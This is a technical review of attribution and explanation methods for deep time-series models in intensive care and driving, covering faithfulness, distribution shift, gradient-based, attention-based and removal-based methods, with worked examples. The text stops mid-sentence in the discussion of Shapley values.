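# Explaining deep time-series models in healthcare and driving, and whether the explanations hold under distribution shift

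## Time-series models, explanations and distribution shift

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as a patient's heart rate every hour or a car's position several times a second. Deep neural networks use time series to warn that a hospital patient is deteriorating, or to forecast where the vehicles and pedestrians around a car will move next. Some predict better than people do. *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* describes a network that uses 96 routine measurements to predict kidney injury after heart and chest surgery. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.901, against 0.745 for experienced clinicians. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

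A score of this kind doesn't show which measurements produced it. Researchers have therefore built explainers, which are methods or auxiliary models meant to show which inputs and times drove a prediction. An explainer's output looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have done less work on whether explainers stay right when the patients or streets differ from those in the training data.

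### The input as a table

*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) builds a benchmark from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. It divides each patient's stay into hourly rows and keeps 17 variables, such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and glucose. If staff recorded a variable twice in an hour, the benchmark uses the later value. If they did not measure it, the benchmark uses the previous value, or a preset normal value if there is no previous one. Another column for each variable marks whether the value was measured (1) or filled in (0). Categorical variables take up several columns each, so the table has 76 columns in total. The first two days of a stay fill 48 rows.

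Driving data describe a vehicle and its neighbours in a set of tables, accompanied by a map of the lanes. Each road user has its own table, called a track, with one row per moment for its position, speed and heading. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which everything up to the last observed moment is history and the predictor has to supply the rest. The driving scenes in *Forecasting the Past* (2026) last ten seconds, five of history and five of future. These tables have fewer gaps than a patient's, but physics limits how much a car's position can change from one row to the next, since a car cannot be in one street now and in another a tenth of a second later.

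### How a network turns the table into a prediction

A recurrent network reads the table one row at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of fixed length, from each row to the next. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, describe this vector as a summary of the whole history, which lets the network discard the rows themselves. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the best-known variety, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It updates a memory cell by

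$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current row and the previous hidden state, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which fix how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. A last layer converts the hidden state into a risk or a forecast. A reading from hour 3 can affect the prediction at hour 40 only through 37 successive updates, which makes its contribution hard to trace.

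A temporal convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis. The filters are causal, meaning that the output for a given moment uses only that moment and earlier ones, and dilated, meaning that they skip over steps. For a filter $f$ of size $k$ and dilation $d$, the output at step $s$ is

$$F(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} f(i)\, x_{s-d\cdot i}$$

*Probabilistic Forecasting with Temporal Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) gives an example in which four layers, with filters of size 2 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, cover 16 time steps. If the prediction comes only from the last position, readings older than those 16 steps cannot affect it, so any explanation that gives them weight is wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital version of this kind of network. It takes 24 hourly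 rows of 34 measurements, passes them through three blocks of dilated filters, averages the result over time and gives a risk between 0% and 100%.

Transformers connect every time step directly to every other. For each step, the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the step's query with the keys of all the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A transformer repeats this operation, called attention, over many layers. Driving models also apply it across road users and pieces of the map, so the forecast for one car can draw on the track of another. Attention weights show how much each step drew on each other step, so they resemble an explanation, but later layers can amplify, cancel or ignore an earlier layer's output.

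A time-series foundation model is a large forecaster pretrained on many datasets and applied to new series without retraining. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares it to a language model, with the observed history as the prompt and the forecast as the continuation. Most early models handled one series at a time, whereas the newest, according to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), infer from the history alone how related variables affect the target. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) does this with a 120-million-parameter transformer that alternates attention along time with attention across related series. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, it beat every model it was compared with, including those fitted to each task. Switching off the attention across series lowered its win rate against other models by 10.7 percentage points, so its forecasts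 do depend on the related series.

Pretrained models also exist for intensive care, though they usually still need some fitting. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) fine-tunes one for 18 separate prediction tasks. Pretraining also complicates explanation. A hospital can check the training support of a network it trained itself, meaning the region of input space that the training data cover, but it mostly cannot do so for a downloaded forecaster that was pretrained on a vast and partly synthetic collection.

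### Three prediction tasks

The simplest task is to assign one label to a whole series. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital, which happened in 13.2% of 21,139 stays. They also use data from the complete stay to identify which of 25 conditions were present.

Forecasting models predict future values. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* uses a recurrent model in two Korean hospitals to predict the course of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, for up to 72 hours. In driving, motion predictors forecast the trajectories of road users, usually with several alternatives for each (six in the tests by Navarro and colleagues).

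The remaining task is to update a risk score at every time step. One part of the Korean system continually re-estimates the chance of kidney injury within seven days. The equivalent task in the MIMIC-III benchmark is to predict the probability of death within the next 24 hours, every hour. This yields 3.4 million predictions, about 2% of which are followed by a death.

The type of output determines what needs explaining. A model that assigns a single label has one output to explain. With a forecast, someone has to choose which part to explain. The braking in second two of the most likely track, for example, may depend on a different nearby road user from the turn in second five. When a score is updated over time, clinicians react either to a high value or to a rise, as Lauritsen and colleagues note, and different measurements may be behind each.

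### Kinds of explanation

An attribution map scores how much each variable at each time step contributed to one prediction, so an input with $D$ variables and $T$ steps gets a $D \times T$ table of scores. Lauritsen and colleagues show such a map for a patient with a sepsis risk of 76.2%. Rapid breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) score highest, and recent readings score higher than older ones even though the values hardly change. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, compute the scores from gradients, and others, such as those based on Shapley values, compute them by removing parts of the input.

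A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different output, preferably with as small a change as possible. For example, an alarm would not have sounded if the patient's lactate had stayed below 2 overnight. But small changes are not always meaningful. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) criticises existing methods for unstable results that look like noise, with small changes scattered across the input that flip the prediction but give a doctor no useful information.

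Rule explanations are short conditional statements, such as "IF breathing rate exceeds 24 in the last six hours AND albumin is low, THEN high sepsis risk". *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) derives these rules from attribution scores, on the grounds that people struggle to read raw scores when many variables and time steps contribute at once. A rule is a stronger claim than an attribution map because it applies to every patient who meets its conditions, so one can count how often the model gives the stated output for those patients. Some newer explainers report learned features instead of individual cells of the input table. They find these features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent data or activations as a combination of a few features.

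### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a domain expert. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction for models of language, and it applies equally well to models of hospital data.

Suppose a sepsis model's score rests mainly on the column that marks whether anyone measured lactate. Doctors order the test when they already suspect sepsis, so this column predicts the diagnosis whatever the test finds. An explanation map that highlighted fast pulse and low blood pressure would satisfy a clinician but misrepresent the model. A faithful map would highlight "lactate measured: yes", which would look odd but reveal that the model relies on the doctors' own suspicion. This example is invented, but *An attention based deep learning model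 of clinical events* (Kaji, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports that its intensive-care networks appeared to attend to proxies for clinicians' decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people trust it without good reason. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. By that standard, Lauritsen and colleagues measured only the plausibility of their maps when they had emergency doctors inspect them.

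Faithfulness is harder to define formally. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls an explainer faithful if the model's output can be predicted from the explanation. This requirement is reasonable but weak, because an explainer could meet it just by encoding the model's output in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. A method might do well in one region of input space and badly in another, so its faithfulness may change when the inputs shift.

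### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the distribution of outcomes given inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, a hospital may start admitting sicker patients, while the prognosis for any given set of readings stays the same. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, if a new treatment protocol means patients get antibiotics three hours earlier, a patient with the same readings as one last year now has a better prognosis.

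Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, list sensor replacement under covariate shift but acknowledge that the two kinds of shift are often inseparable in practice. For example, if a new oximeter reads two points lower than the old one, a patient recorded at 92 would previously have been recorded at 94. The body works as before, but the model receives only the recorded number, and the risk associated with a recorded 92 has fallen.

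Moving a model to a new hospital also mixes both kinds of shift. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* notes that hospitals can differ in their patients, monitoring protocols, documentation, availability of laboratory tests, and how clinicians make decisions. The drop in performance may be modest. The review *Machine learning for acute kidney injury* reports that the Korean kidney model had an AUC of 0.88 in internal validation and 0.84 in external validation.

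A change of city can reduce accuracy more. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model trained only on Boston data had an average path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic also drives on the other side of the road. The model plans from camera images, so some of the increase may come from how the streets look. To isolate the effect of road layout, Navarro and colleagues withheld one group of layouts from training and tested four transformer predictors on it. The error at the end of the predicted track rose by 8% to 37%. The withheld roads were mostly long and straight, and a crude predictor without any map did slightly better on them than on the familiar ones, so the error probably rose more because the roads were unfamiliar than because they were difficult.

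Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends partly on preprocessing. Many forecasting models rescale each window of data by its own mean and spread, so a household that uses twice the usual amount of electricity still produces inputs in the normal range. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, found that this rescaling helps with shifts over time and between series. It does not correct for a change in how future values depend on past ones, and on road-traffic data it gave somewhat worse forecasts than ordinary scaling.

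### Two questions about shift

Writers on explanation use "out-of-distribution" for two different problems, one with inputs that an explanation method generates and one with inputs from the real world. Oublal and colleagues raise both in the same introduction.

An explainer can itself query the model outside its training support. To learn whether a car's recent track mattered, many methods blank out part of it and run the model again. If the blank is filled with zeros, the car appears to jump to the origin of the map and back within a fraction of a second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the model is extrapolating on such off-support inputs, and that a large change in the output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the missing part. This can happen even when the original input shows an ordinary car on a familiar street. Realistic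 replacements reduce the problem, but they require a second model to generate them, and that model must also be validated.

Do explanations stay faithful when the real inputs themselves, such as data from an unfamiliar patient or street, lie outside the training support? An explainer with learned parts can fail on such inputs even if it creates no artificial ones, because those parts were also trained on the old data. Ozechi (2026) asks nearly the same question in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, but about tree-based models for fraud detection, not deep networks on time series.

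These problems combine when someone tries to measure whether explanations hold under distribution shift. Ozechi checks faithfulness by replacing the five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period and recording how much the model's score changes. This form of deletion test also creates artificial inputs. If the result changes after a shift, the explanations may have become less faithful, or the training medians may form less realistic combinations with the new data.

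The faithfulness of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose the new oximeter reads too low, a model trained before its introduction raises a false alarm, and the attribution map ranks oxygen saturation highest. The prediction is wrong, but the explanation is faithful because the alarm did depend on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method should be able to explain both correct and incorrect predictions. In this case the map would also be useful, since it would lead the engineer to check the sensor.

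## Attribution from gradients and attention

Developers train a neural network by computing gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a number inside the network changes. Computing gradients for the inputs gives the kind of attribution map that takes the least computation. Each reading's score is the gradient of the output with respect to that reading, usually multiplied by the reading itself. In a linear model, this product is the input's weight times its value, which is exactly what the input contributes to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point for deep networks too, but a deep network's gradient only describes the effect of very small changes to the input.

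### Saturated outputs

Gradient attribution fails when an output is saturated, meaning that more evidence no longer changes it. Take an alarm score f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), where a = 1 stands for a fast pulse and b = 1 for low blood pressure. Either sign alone brings the score to its maximum of 1. For a patient with both signs, a + b is 2, and a small change in either leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, so the attribution map assigns no importance to either sign, even though the score is at its maximum.

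Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same kind of function to show that removing one input at a time doesn't help. When input *a* is set to 0, input *b* alone still keeps the score at 1. Real risk scores flatten less abruptly, but a model that outputs 99% also responds very little to small changes in its inputs.

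### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat spot by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, the reference series for the comparison, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score for input i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, software averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points on the path. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the patient and the baseline. This property is called completeness. If the total is off, the path needs more points. This checks the arithmetic but not whether the baseline is sensible.

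The baseline (0, 0) represents a patient with neither sign. Along the path from this baseline, both inputs of the alarm example rise together from 0 to 1. The score rises until both inputs reach 0.5 and then stays flat. Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each sign gets an attribution of 0.5. These add up to 1, the total increase in the score.

With baseline (1, 0), a patient whose pulse was already fast, both features get 0. The pulse doesn't change along the path, and blood pressure does change, but the score is 1 all the way. Completeness still holds, because 1 − 1 = 0. Both maps are correct. The map with baseline (0, 0) shows what separates this patient from a healthy one, and the map with baseline (1, 0) shows what the low blood pressure added to a fast pulse. If the baseline isn't stated, readers can't tell which comparison a map shows.

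Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, properties that they think any attribution should have. Implementation invariance says that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for an input if only that input differs from the baseline and the output differs too. They prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the one that follows a straight line from the baseline to the input always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

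*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs still rest on assumptions, because they fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over several paths also satisfies the axioms but can give a different answer. For the function min(a, b), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to a. Averaging over the possible orders in which the inputs are changed, as Shapley methods do, gives a and b half each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

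### Baselines and paths for a series

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. A patient record has no obvious equivalent. Explainers for time series typically set every value to zero. This baseline represents a patient with average readings at every hour if the developers have rescaled each variable to have a mean of zero, but otherwise it represents a patient with a heart rate of zero.

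The path from the baseline to the input also causes problems. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING* that a zero baseline scales down every reading by the same factor. The partly scaled series may lie outside the training distribution, where the gradients may not mean much. Scaling also preserves the pattern over time, so the method never captures what happens when that pattern breaks. *TIMING* instead keeps randomly chosen segments of the series at their real values, scales down the rest, and averages the results over many such choices.

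Holding some readings fixed changes what the scores mean, as the alarm example shows. Suppose that while one sign moves from 0 to 1, the other stays at 1 half of the time and moves with it the other half. Each sign gets 0 when the other stays at 1 and 0.5 when both move, for an average of 0.25. The scores add up to 0.5, although the alarm rose by 1. The intermediate inputs are more realistic, but the scores no longer add up to the full difference from a single baseline.

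### Passing credit back through the layers

Integrated gradients needs a gradient for every point on the path, but DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) needs only one backward pass. It compares each neuron's activation for the patient with its activation for the baseline. It then divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier, and chains these multipliers through the layers much as backpropagation chains gradients.

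A network could compute the alarm as 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − a − b). Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the quantity 1 − a − b falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while h falls by 1, from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each sign gets 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

The two methods don't always agree, because finite differences do not generally obey the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT scores. Two hospitals could therefore use models that predict the same risk for every patient but produce different attribution maps. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found DeepLIFT unreliable on clinical models with attention, where it sometimes did worse than random scores.

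Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the inputs. In the simplest version, neuron j passes to neuron i the share

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}\,a_k}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two neurons, and $R_j$ is the credit that j received. The shares add up to $R_j$, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This is a weak guarantee, since there are many ways to divide a fixed total and most of them would be wrong.

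In an early clinical example, Lauritsen and colleagues applied relevance propagation to their convolutional early-warning system. They explain the logit, the number that the last layer converts into a percentage, rather than the percentage itself, which flattens near 100%. Their network has no constant terms, so doubling all the inputs doubles the logit, and the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from zero to the patient's data. They note that in this setting simple relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and gradient times input would all give the same map.

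In the middle layers, the attribution rules pass credit only through positive weights, to keep the explanations simple. A reading can therefore be marked as relevant or irrelevant, but never as evidence against illness. At the input layer, the rules divide a neuron's credit among the readings in proportion to their squared weights, so a reading's share doesn't depend on its value. A reassuring lactate level could appear in the explanation next to an alarming pulse, and the clinician would have to rely on their own knowledge to tell them apart.

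Lauritsen and colleagues also discussed results with emergency clinicians throughout development, partly to make sure that the models had learned some established medical correlations. This was a reasonable way to build a warning system, but it makes doctors' approval of the finished maps weaker evidence, because plausibility had already guided the design.

### Moving one reading at a time

Another way to avoid strange intermediate inputs is to interpolate one element at a time. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, proposed this for language models, because interpolating every word of a sentence at once can change its meaning. Each word gets its own baseline, which is the full sentence with only that word masked. Completeness then holds for each word separately, but the scores do not add up to the difference from one common baseline. The amount of computation grows with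 the length of the input, so a 48-hour stay would need 48 paths instead of one.

It also brings back the saturation problem. In the alarm example, moving a from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1 never changes the score, so a gets an attribution of 0, and b does too when the roles are swapped. Hospital data contain many such redundancies. A pulse that is fast at two o'clock is usually still fast at three, and if either reading alone would have produced the same score, moving them one at a time gives credit to neither.

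*Temporal integrated gradients* is a version for series that arrive over time. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, describes it as part of a software library for explaining time-series models. To score the reading at hour t, the method cuts off everything after t, keeps all earlier readings at their real values, and moves only the newest one:

$$\bar{x}_{[:t]} = (x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, \bar{x}_t)$$

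Here $\bar{x}_t$ is the baseline value for hour t. Suppose the fast pulse in the alarm example appears an hour before the low blood pressure. When the pulse reading arrives, the score rises from 0 to 1, so the pulse gets full credit. When the blood pressure reading arrives, the score is already 1, so the blood pressure gets no credit. These credits accurately describe what each reading added when it arrived, but they are a poor guide to what supports the alarm now, because the low blood pressure would keep it going even if the pulse recovered.

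### One map for every hour

A model that updates a risk score every hour makes a series of predictions, each with its own attribution map. The pulse at hour 10 may matter a great deal to the risk at hour 12 and hardly at all to the risk at hour 40. Enguehard's library therefore adds a dimension to the attributions, giving T × T × D scores for T hours and D variables. A 48-hour stay with 17 variables produces 48 maps, which contain 19,992 scores in total even if each map covers only the hours up to its own prediction.

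None of these maps shows directly why the risk changed. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delta-XAI* that a sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% before and bad news if it was 10%. In their example, a patient's risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. A map for the last prediction would still highlight the readings behind the high risk, but the doctor wants to know what improved. Missing measurements cause a similar problem. If every value in the latest hour is copied from an earlier one and the model favours recent rows, an ordinary map can credit the copies instead of the real measurements.

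Delta-XAI treats the change itself as the output to explain. The model f sees a window of the last W hours, and the framework defines a new function over two overlapping windows:

$$g(X) = f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2}) - f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1})$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the times of the earlier and later predictions. Kim and colleagues applied 14 existing explainers to this function, most of them without modification. For integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, this means subtracting the earlier map from the later one. They prove that the difference splits into the effect of readings that have just entered the window, the change in effect of readings in both windows, and the lost effect of readings that have dropped out. A patient's predicted risk can therefore fall just because an episode of low blood pressure is now more than W hours old.

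Their own method, SWING, also changes the baseline and the path. It replaces the series of zeros with the patient's own window from one hour before, and when the two predictions are more than an hour apart, the path goes through the real windows in between. With a different baseline for each prediction, the scores would no longer add up to the change in risk, so SWING computes attributions from both baselines to both predictions and averages them.

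The points on this path are much closer to real data than patient readings that all shrink towards zero. They are still artificial, because the midpoint between two consecutive windows smooths out sudden changes. If the table has columns that mark whether staff measured a value, the midpoint can also put those columns halfway between "measured" and "not measured".

With the past-window baseline, a variable that stays constant throughout the windows also gets a score of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues wanted this for copied values. But suppose a model reacts more strongly to falling blood pressure when albumin is low. If albumin stays constant at a low level, SWING attributes the entire rise in predicted risk to blood pressure, even though the risk would have risen less in a patient with normal albumin.

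SWING outperformed the 14 other explainers on most of the deletion tests that Kim and colleagues ran. In one case they show, a drop in blood pressure raises the risk and a rise in oxygen saturation lowers it. This fits medical knowledge, but it shows only that the map is plausible. Like other gradient methods, SWING has no trained parts of its own that could become outdated at a new hospital. But its path consists of the new patient's own windows, so if that patient lies outside the training support, most of the path does too.

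### Models designed to be read through their weights

All of these methods explain a network after training. Some developers have instead built networks whose attention weights are meant to serve as the explanation. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) introduced one for hospital records. Using data on 263,683 patients of the American health system Sutter Health, it predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network.

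RETAIN first turns each visit j into a vector $v_j$, a plain sum of learned vectors for the codes recorded at that visit, such as diagnoses and drugs. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a single weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and the other produces a vector of weights $\beta_j$ for the entries of $v_j$. The prediction depends only on the weighted sum

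$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$$

Because the model only adds terms after computing the weights α and β, its score before conversion to a probability splits exactly into one contribution from each code in each visit. Choi and colleagues hold α and β fixed when they compute these contributions.

But α and β are not fixed, because the recurrent networks compute them from the same records. Suppose two visits point equally strongly to heart failure, and each has a weight of 0.5 and contributes 1 to a score of 2. The visit weights must sum to one, so without the second visit, the first could have a weight of 1 and contribute 2. RETAIN's formula gives the second visit half of the credit, even though removing it would leave the score at 2. As with the choice of baseline, whether the number is correct depends on the question, because it measures what the visit contributed under the computed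 weights and not how the score would change without it.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer applies the idea to forecasting several steps ahead. In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) note that ordinary attention can show which time steps matter but not which variables matter within a step. Their model therefore also gives each variable a weight at every time step, with the weights summing to one. Recurrent layers process the weighted inputs, and an attention layer then connects distant time steps. Lim and colleagues use the weights to find variables that matter across a whole dataset, identify lasting patterns such as seasonal cycles, and detect unusual events.

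As in RETAIN, the variable weights don't capture all of a variable's influence. The network computes them from all the variables together, so a variable with a weight near zero can still alter the forecast by changing the weights of the others. For example, whether a patient is on a ventilator could determine how much the model relies on oxygen saturation, while contributing little to the forecast directly. Someone who read only the weights would conclude that the ventilator didn't matter.

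### The dispute over attention

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention is only one route by which an input can influence a recurrent network, since information also travels through the memory cell and the hidden state. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on a range of language tasks and found that its weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient measures of importance. They could also find very different attention weights that led to equivalent predictions. If the weights can change that much without affecting the output, they do not explain it well.

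Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model depends on what one means by explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, since it learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. In one of their four proposed tests, they froze attention weights from trained models and checked how well the weights worked in a separate diagnostic setting. Alternative weights, chosen to differ from the learned ones without changing the predictions, performed poorly, so the learned weights seem to contain information about the task.

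This is a good defence of attention as a useful part of a model, but an attribution map implies something stronger, that the output depends most on the highest-scoring readings. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that developers who want faithful importance scores already have methods designed to produce them, such as integrated gradients, and asks why they should prefer attention.

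Attention weights can also vary between training runs. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) finds that attention can be extremely unstable across networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training, notably on a diabetes dataset from the MIMIC hospital records. The weights could still be faithful to each network, because the networks might have learned different things. But a hospital that retrains its model could see the highlighted inputs change for no medical reason.

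### Attention weighted by gradients

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines attention with methods that trace the output back to the input. It improves on rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Rollout assumes that the layers combine linearly, and its map doesn't depend on which output is being explained, so it would give the same map for sepsis and kidney injury in a model that predicts both.

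Their method looks at each block of a transformer and computes

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Here $R^{(b)}$ is the credit that a form of relevance propagation gives to each attention weight in block b, and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. The method multiplies the two, keeps only the positive part and averages over the block's heads, which are parallel attention calculations. The identity matrix I represents the connections that carry each time step's information past the attention layer. Multiplying the blocks' matrices together gives a table C. The scores are in the row for the position from which the model predicts.

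Suppose a transformer gives hour 10 an attention weight of 0.7, but later layers discard what came from that hour. Raw attention would rank hour 10 first, while Chefer's method would give that weight no relevance because its gradient is 0. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the same researchers later extended the method to networks in which one set of inputs attends to another, a structure many driving models have.

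Chefer and colleagues developed the method for images and text, but it also works on hospital data. Fan and colleagues compared it with five other explainers on models trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC records. It was the most faithful in their deletion tests. Integrated gradients came close but took about 15 times as long. The method needs attention layers, but adding one to a recurrent clinical model barely affected the model's accuracy.

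It still shares some weaknesses with simpler methods. Because it drops negative values, it can't show which readings lowered the risk. It takes gradients only at the actual input, so it scores every reading zero when the output is completely flat, as with the saturated alarm. It also produces one score for each position in the transformer's input, so if each position holds an hour of measurements, the scores show which hours mattered but not whether pulse or blood pressure was responsible.

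## Attribution by removing or replacing parts of a series

Removal methods usually need only a network's outputs, whereas gradient methods need access to its internals. A removal method hides part of the input, runs the model again and scores the hidden part by how much the prediction changes. The simplest version, occlusion, hides one reading or one group of readings at a time. If hiding the pulse lowers a patient's predicted sepsis risk from 60% to 35%, the pulse gets a score of 25 percentage points.

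As in the saturated alarm example, occlusion gives no credit to either of two signs when each alone would keep the alarm on. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, note the same problem with successive readings of one variable.

### What replaces a removed value

A network built for 48 rows and 76 columns needs 3,648 numbers, so an explainer must replace any value it removes with another number. Each of the usual replacements can create a series that no patient or car would produce.

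Zero is as problematic a replacement value as it is a baseline, and even a variable's mean can create an impossible combination of readings. Suppose a patient in shock has a systolic blood pressure of 60 and a diastolic pressure of 35, and the average diastolic pressure in the training data is 65. Replacing only the diastolic reading with the average puts it above the systolic reading, which is by definition the peak pressure.

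Repeating the last value works better for slowly changing variables such as albumin, but it works badly for movement. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might have its position recorded ten times a second. If an explainer hides one second of the track by repeating the last position, the car appears to stop instantly, stay still for a second and then jump 11 metres in a tenth of a second.

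One form of occlusion replaces a value with one sampled from those the variable takes in the data, which keeps the replacement within the variable's normal range. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) tested this method in *What went wrong and when?*. On artificial series with a steady trend, it still produced unlikely inputs, because a value can be common in the series as a whole but very unusual at a particular moment.

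In hospital tables, one fairly natural way to remove a laboratory result is to copy the previous value and set the marker column to 0, as the MIMIC-III benchmark does when nobody ran the test. The resulting row looks much like those in the training data, and the score reflects both the result and the fact that someone ordered the test. If the explainer changes the value but leaves the marker at 1, the row describes a patient who had the test and got a different result, so the score reflects only the result.

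### Shapley values and two sensors that always agree

Shapley values deal with inputs that back each other up by removing them in every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the players are the $n$ inputs, which form the set $N$. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the explainer keeps the inputs in $S$ and replaces the rest. The score of input $i$ is

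$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much the output changes when $i$ is added. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the real prediction and the prediction with every input replaced.

The result depends heavily on how the explainer replaces the inputs it removes. Suppose an intensive-care unit measures blood pressure with both an arterial line $a$ (a catheter in an artery) and a cuff $c$, and the two always agree in the training data. The model uses only the arterial line, so $f(a, c) = a$. The current patient's reading is 1 on both sensors, on a scale where the average is 0.

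Independent replacement ignores the known sensor when filling in the missing one, and here uses the average. Conditional replacement estimates the missing value from the known sensor.

| Sensors kept | Output with independent replacement | Output with conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Arterial line only | 1 | 1 |
| Cuff only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, each of the two possible orders has a weight of one half. Under independent replacement,

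$$\phi_a = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_c = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

These scores correctly show that the model ignores the cuff. But to compute them, the explainer had to run the model on the off-support points (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the sensors disagree. The formula $f = a$ happens to hold at these points, but training does not constrain a real network's output there.

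Under conditional replacement,

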